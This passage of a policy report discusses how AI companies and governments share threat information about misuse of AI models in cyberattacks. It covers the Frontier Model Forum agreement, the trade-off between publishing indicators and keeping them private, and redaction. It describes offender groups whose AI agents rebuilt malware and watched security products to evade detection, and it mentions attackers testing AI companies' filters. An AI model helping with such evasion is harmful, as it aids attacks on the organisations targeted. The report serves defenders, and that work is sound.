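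Anthropic concludes that AI has shifted the burden back onto defenders, "at least in theory". It describes how the process worked but not how long a rebuild took or how many the agents completed, so the amount of effort saved is unknown. Some of the malware also stopped victims' computers from receiving security updates, so even a fingerprint that defenders shared promptly might never have reached those computers.

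Information at the top of the pyramid, about the group's methods, remained more useful. The group often broke into email accounts through device code phishing, in which the attacker starts a sign-in and tricks the victim into approving it on the real login page. A company that restricts this kind of sign-in is protected against this technique however often the agents rebuild their malware. Hotels could likewise act on Microsoft's account of how the group attacked their guests, even if they had no specific addresses or files to look for.

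One case isn't enough to conclude that techniques will remain hard to change. The same report describes a lone hacktivist who used Claude to develop and debug a new way into WordPress websites in a single session. If agents can find and test new methods as easily as they rebuild files, the top of the pyramid will become less useful too. However, none of the cyber operations Anthropic described in September relied on an entirely new kind of attack.

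The pyramid has no level for AI accounts, yet the group depended on Anthropic's models to rebuild its malware. Anthropic could ban the group's accounts and stop the rebuilding until the group found another model. The agents' standing instructions may therefore have been more valuable to other AI companies than any file fingerprint was to antivirus firms. The group could have had a model reword them, but it would first have had to know that a company was looking for them.

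### Channels in use

The main channel between AI companies is a voluntary agreement that all the member firms of the Frontier Model Forum signed in March 2025. The members are Amazon, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI. The Frontier Model Forum's *Information Sharing, Incident Reporting, and Incident Response for Frontier AI Risks* (2026) sets out three kinds of information they may share:

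- weaknesses in models, such as jailbreaks;
- threats, including possible attackers and technical indicators;
- dangerous capabilities, such as the ability to help with biological weapons or cyberattacks.

The agreement is narrower than this list suggests, because it defines threats as attempts to gain unauthorised access to AI models or to manipulate them. Stolen access keys clearly fit that definition. A romance scammer who pays for his own account and breaks no safeguards probably doesn't fit any of the three categories, though he is misusing a model. Companies can still share such cases directly, as OpenAI did when it told Anthropic about the political operator in Kenya.

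In February 2026, the Frontier Model Forum's *FMF Information-Sharing of Frontier AI Threats and Vulnerabilities* reported that members had shared security weaknesses, collections of jailbreaks and improved safety procedures. They had also used the agreement to develop guidance and test data on dual-use prompts, which either a defender or an offender might send. In May, the Forum added that the shared information had led to "concrete safety and security improvements". Neither document gives the number of indicators the members exchanged, how many matched an account elsewhere, or how many of those accounts a company banned before their users did harm. The Forum could publish these totals without naming anyone, and they would show whether sharing gives any lead time.

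The agreement also leaves out many companies whose models offenders use. Of the four developers whose models the CLOSEDQUORUM malware queried, only Google belongs to the Forum. Hugging Face, which hosted the model that PROMPTSTEAL used, is not a member either. The Forum plans to try sharing with other frontier AI companies.

AI companies also share information with governments. Meserole, the Forum's executive director, told Congress in June 2026 that many developers already have voluntary arrangements with the US government, including its Center for AI Standards and Innovation. The same week, President Trump ordered officials to design a voluntary framework to give the government early access to advanced models, according to the House Homeland Security Committee's *Subcommittee Chairman Ogles Opens Hearing on Frontier AI Models* (2026). Early access could help officials prepare for what a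 model can do, but it wouldn't show them who is misusing a model already in use.

Hersman (2026), in *Before the Next Mythos Moment*, argues for creating an AI threat fusion centre. *How Durable is Our Visibility into AI Cyberattacks?* proposes a public-interest exchange that would combine signals from AI developers, cloud companies and others. Muncaster (2026), in *NVIDIA Group Proposes SAFE Initiative for Agentic Threat Intel Sharing*, reported that the Open Secure AI Alliance, an NVIDIA-linked group, announced plans in August for a Shared AI Findings Exchange.

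Meserole would rather strengthen existing channels because building on trusted relationships is faster, and he is probably right about that. But the existing AI channel serves six large companies, and an offender who divides an attack among several providers can easily include one outside the group. A wider exchange would have a better chance of connecting the parts of such an attack, provided its members trusted one another enough to share information.

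### Legal, privacy and competition limits

Companies may withhold information because they fear penalties from regulators, lost competitive advantage or legal liability, according to the Frontier Model Forum. The Forum also warns that companies will share less if joining an exchange makes them subject to reporting requirements. The most useful material for early warning often concerns something that hasn't caused harm yet, such as a refused request to plan an attack. The Forum thinks voluntary channels suit these early signs better than compulsory reports do.

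Competition law is a particular problem because the companies are rivals. If they agree on which customers to refuse, a regulator may suspect them of dividing up the market. The Forum's agreement therefore lets members use shared information only for safety and security, for example to improve their detection systems or their profiles of attackers.

The dispute over distillation, in which a developer trains its model on a rival's answers, shows how much the law can slow information sharing. On 6 April 2026, OpenAI, Anthropic and Google's parent company announced plans to use the Forum to share information about Chinese copying, according to FDD's *The American AI Sector Bands Together To Stop Chinese Theft* (2026). Two months later, according to Legis1's summary of the congressional hearing, Meserole said that competition law had prevented even basic conversations in the industry about countering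 distillation. The announcement therefore doesn't show that the companies were sharing much by June. In his written testimony, Meserole asked for clear guidance on what companies may share under competition and export control law, and on when the public could obtain information they had given to the government.

Andy Ogles, who chairs the House subcommittee on cybersecurity and infrastructure protection, noted at the same hearing that the US cybersecurity agency CISA has had powers for ordinary cyber threats under the Cybersecurity Information Sharing Act of 2015. Organizations commonly share internet addresses under such arrangements. A user's conversation with a chatbot is much more sensitive, since it may contain his name, his employer's documents or details about his victims.

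Mistakes can also spread. Suppose one company wrongly bans five people in every hundred, and the other members of a sharing group automatically ban everyone on its list. Those five would lose access to most of the leading models. Recipients should therefore treat a shared indicator as a reason to investigate, and ban the user only if their own records support it.

### The dispute over publication

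Private channels leave out most potential victims, so AI companies also publish reports. Security researchers criticised Anthropic's November 2025 report on the Chinese espionage campaign because it contained no indicators. Without them, organisations couldn't search their own records for signs of the attackers, and outside experts couldn't compare the campaign with other known activity.

The critics had a good point, though indicators would have done little to block new attacks two months after Anthropic detected the campaign. Li and colleagues treated an internet address as valid for 30 days, a period several feeds also used. But old indicators can still reveal a past break-in, and some last much longer. In three of the malware feeds, more than 40% of the addresses had already been listed two years earlier.

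Public reports also commonly omit indicators. Bouwman and colleagues found that vendors publish a small share of their reports as marketing and keep the accompanying indicators for paying customers. Potential victims whom Anthropic hadn't notified privately could not get the details.

Anthropic's September 2026 report lists indicators for five of its six cyber cases, all except the group in Hunan. They include internet addresses the attackers connected from, domains they controlled and Telegram groups they used. Publishing them addresses much of the criticism. But Anthropic had stopped some of the activity as early as December 2025, so some of the indicators may have been nine months old by the time the report came out.

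The case for publishing is that attackers often reuse the same methods against many targets, while each victim sees only its own attack. A small charity can't afford a vendor's subscription and won't be invited to join the Frontier Model Forum, so a public report may be its only warning. Publication also lets outsiders challenge a company's claims, such as the exaggerated request rate that Anthropic had to correct in November 2025.

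People who want to publish less worry that offenders may learn a method, or may learn that defenders have detected them. These risks call for different precautions. Publishing a list of internet addresses alerts the group using them, which can then move to new ones, but it doesn't show anyone how to attack. Other offenders may learn from a description of a technique, but the group that used it can't easily change it. For example, according to Anthropic's account of the hacktivist, he exploited a timing flaw in how WordPress reinstalls itself. Website owners can use that detail to look for intruders, but it can also help a skilled attacker look for the flaw.

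The defenders who most need a public warning are often the slowest to act on it. If a large bank blocks a new method within a day and a small charity takes three months, publication may leave the charity worse off during those months. Whether to publish right away depends on how many attackers already know the method. Publication mostly helps defenders when several groups already use it, but there is a stronger case for fixing the flaw first if a single group has kept the method to itself.

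### Evidence that publication has helped offenders

There is good evidence that offenders use tools that others publish, such as PentAGI and ARTEX. *How Durable is Our Visibility into AI Cyberattacks?* also lists PentestGPT, HexStrike-AI and CyberStrikeAI as free tools that criminals have used in real attacks.

Offenders also use technical details about flaws. The Hunan group's agents looked up published attack code while forming theories about new flaws, and one ShinyHunters affiliate apparently collected bug-bounty reports to learn about its targets. Published attack code is also the strongest predictor in EPSS, the system that forecasts which flaws attackers will use. But publication may not cause the attacks, because researchers tend to write code for flaws that attackers would want anyway.

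It is much harder to show that an offender learned something from a report about misuse. Autonomous attacks became more common after Anthropic described the espionage campaign, but the increase had other likely causes, such as better coding agents. Investigators would need more direct evidence, such as an offender's prompt that quotes a company's report. Prompt logs from attackers' computers might contain such a prompt.

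The Russian group shows that offenders care about what defenders can detect. But its agents monitored detection by security products, so the group didn't have to wait for a published list of indicators. Keeping a file fingerprint secret may do little against such a group.

Offenders have to test an AI company's own filters on the company's service, where every attempt leaves a record, because they can't get a copy to test privately. Keeping the details of these filters secret should therefore delay offenders more than withholding old internet addresses would, so companies have a better reason to do it.

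### Restricted groups, delay and redaction

Companies can share indicators with a restricted group rather than publish them all or keep them to themselves. Commercial vendors do this by vetting customers, so that attackers can't easily see what the vendors have detected.

Suppose attackers plan to use one server against 40 organisations over the next month, and ten belong to a sharing group. If an AI company warns only the group, those ten can block the server, and the attackers may not realise why their attempts are failing. If the company publishes the server's address, all 40 can block it, but the attackers will probably move to a new server within hours. Publication would still help all 40 check whether they had already been attacked from the old one. A sensible compromise is to warn the group immediately and publish the address once the attackers have abandoned it.

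This works less well for techniques, because the 30 organisations outside the group would remain exposed to a method that the attackers can't easily change. The company could instead publish detection and blocking guidance as soon as possible, without the details needed to use the method.

A delay should also have a fixed end date. Otherwise, a company can keep postponing an embarrassing report, and outsiders can't tell whether it is being cautious or reluctant. The right length depends on the information. A few weeks may be enough for an internet address, while a serious flaw should usually stay private until the developer releases a fix.

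Some developers already redact what they release. The maker of HexStrike-AI withheld the most dangerous parts of the tool for fear of helping attackers, but criminals have still used the rest in real attacks. The Frontier Model Forum plans to share some tools and resources privately because it considers them too sensitive to publish.

AI could make redaction faster. Vasan and colleagues inserted details identifying victims into five incident reports and asked Claude Opus 4.8, GPT-5.5 and GLM 5.2 to remove them. When the instructions put privacy first, the models found nearly every identifying detail. But they had trouble distinguishing attackers' infrastructure from victims' infrastructure, and they didn't judge which details the recipients would need. If a model deletes the attacker's address along with the victim's, the report is of little use to recipients. An analyst still has to check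 each report, so companies that want to send warnings quickly need someone available to do it.
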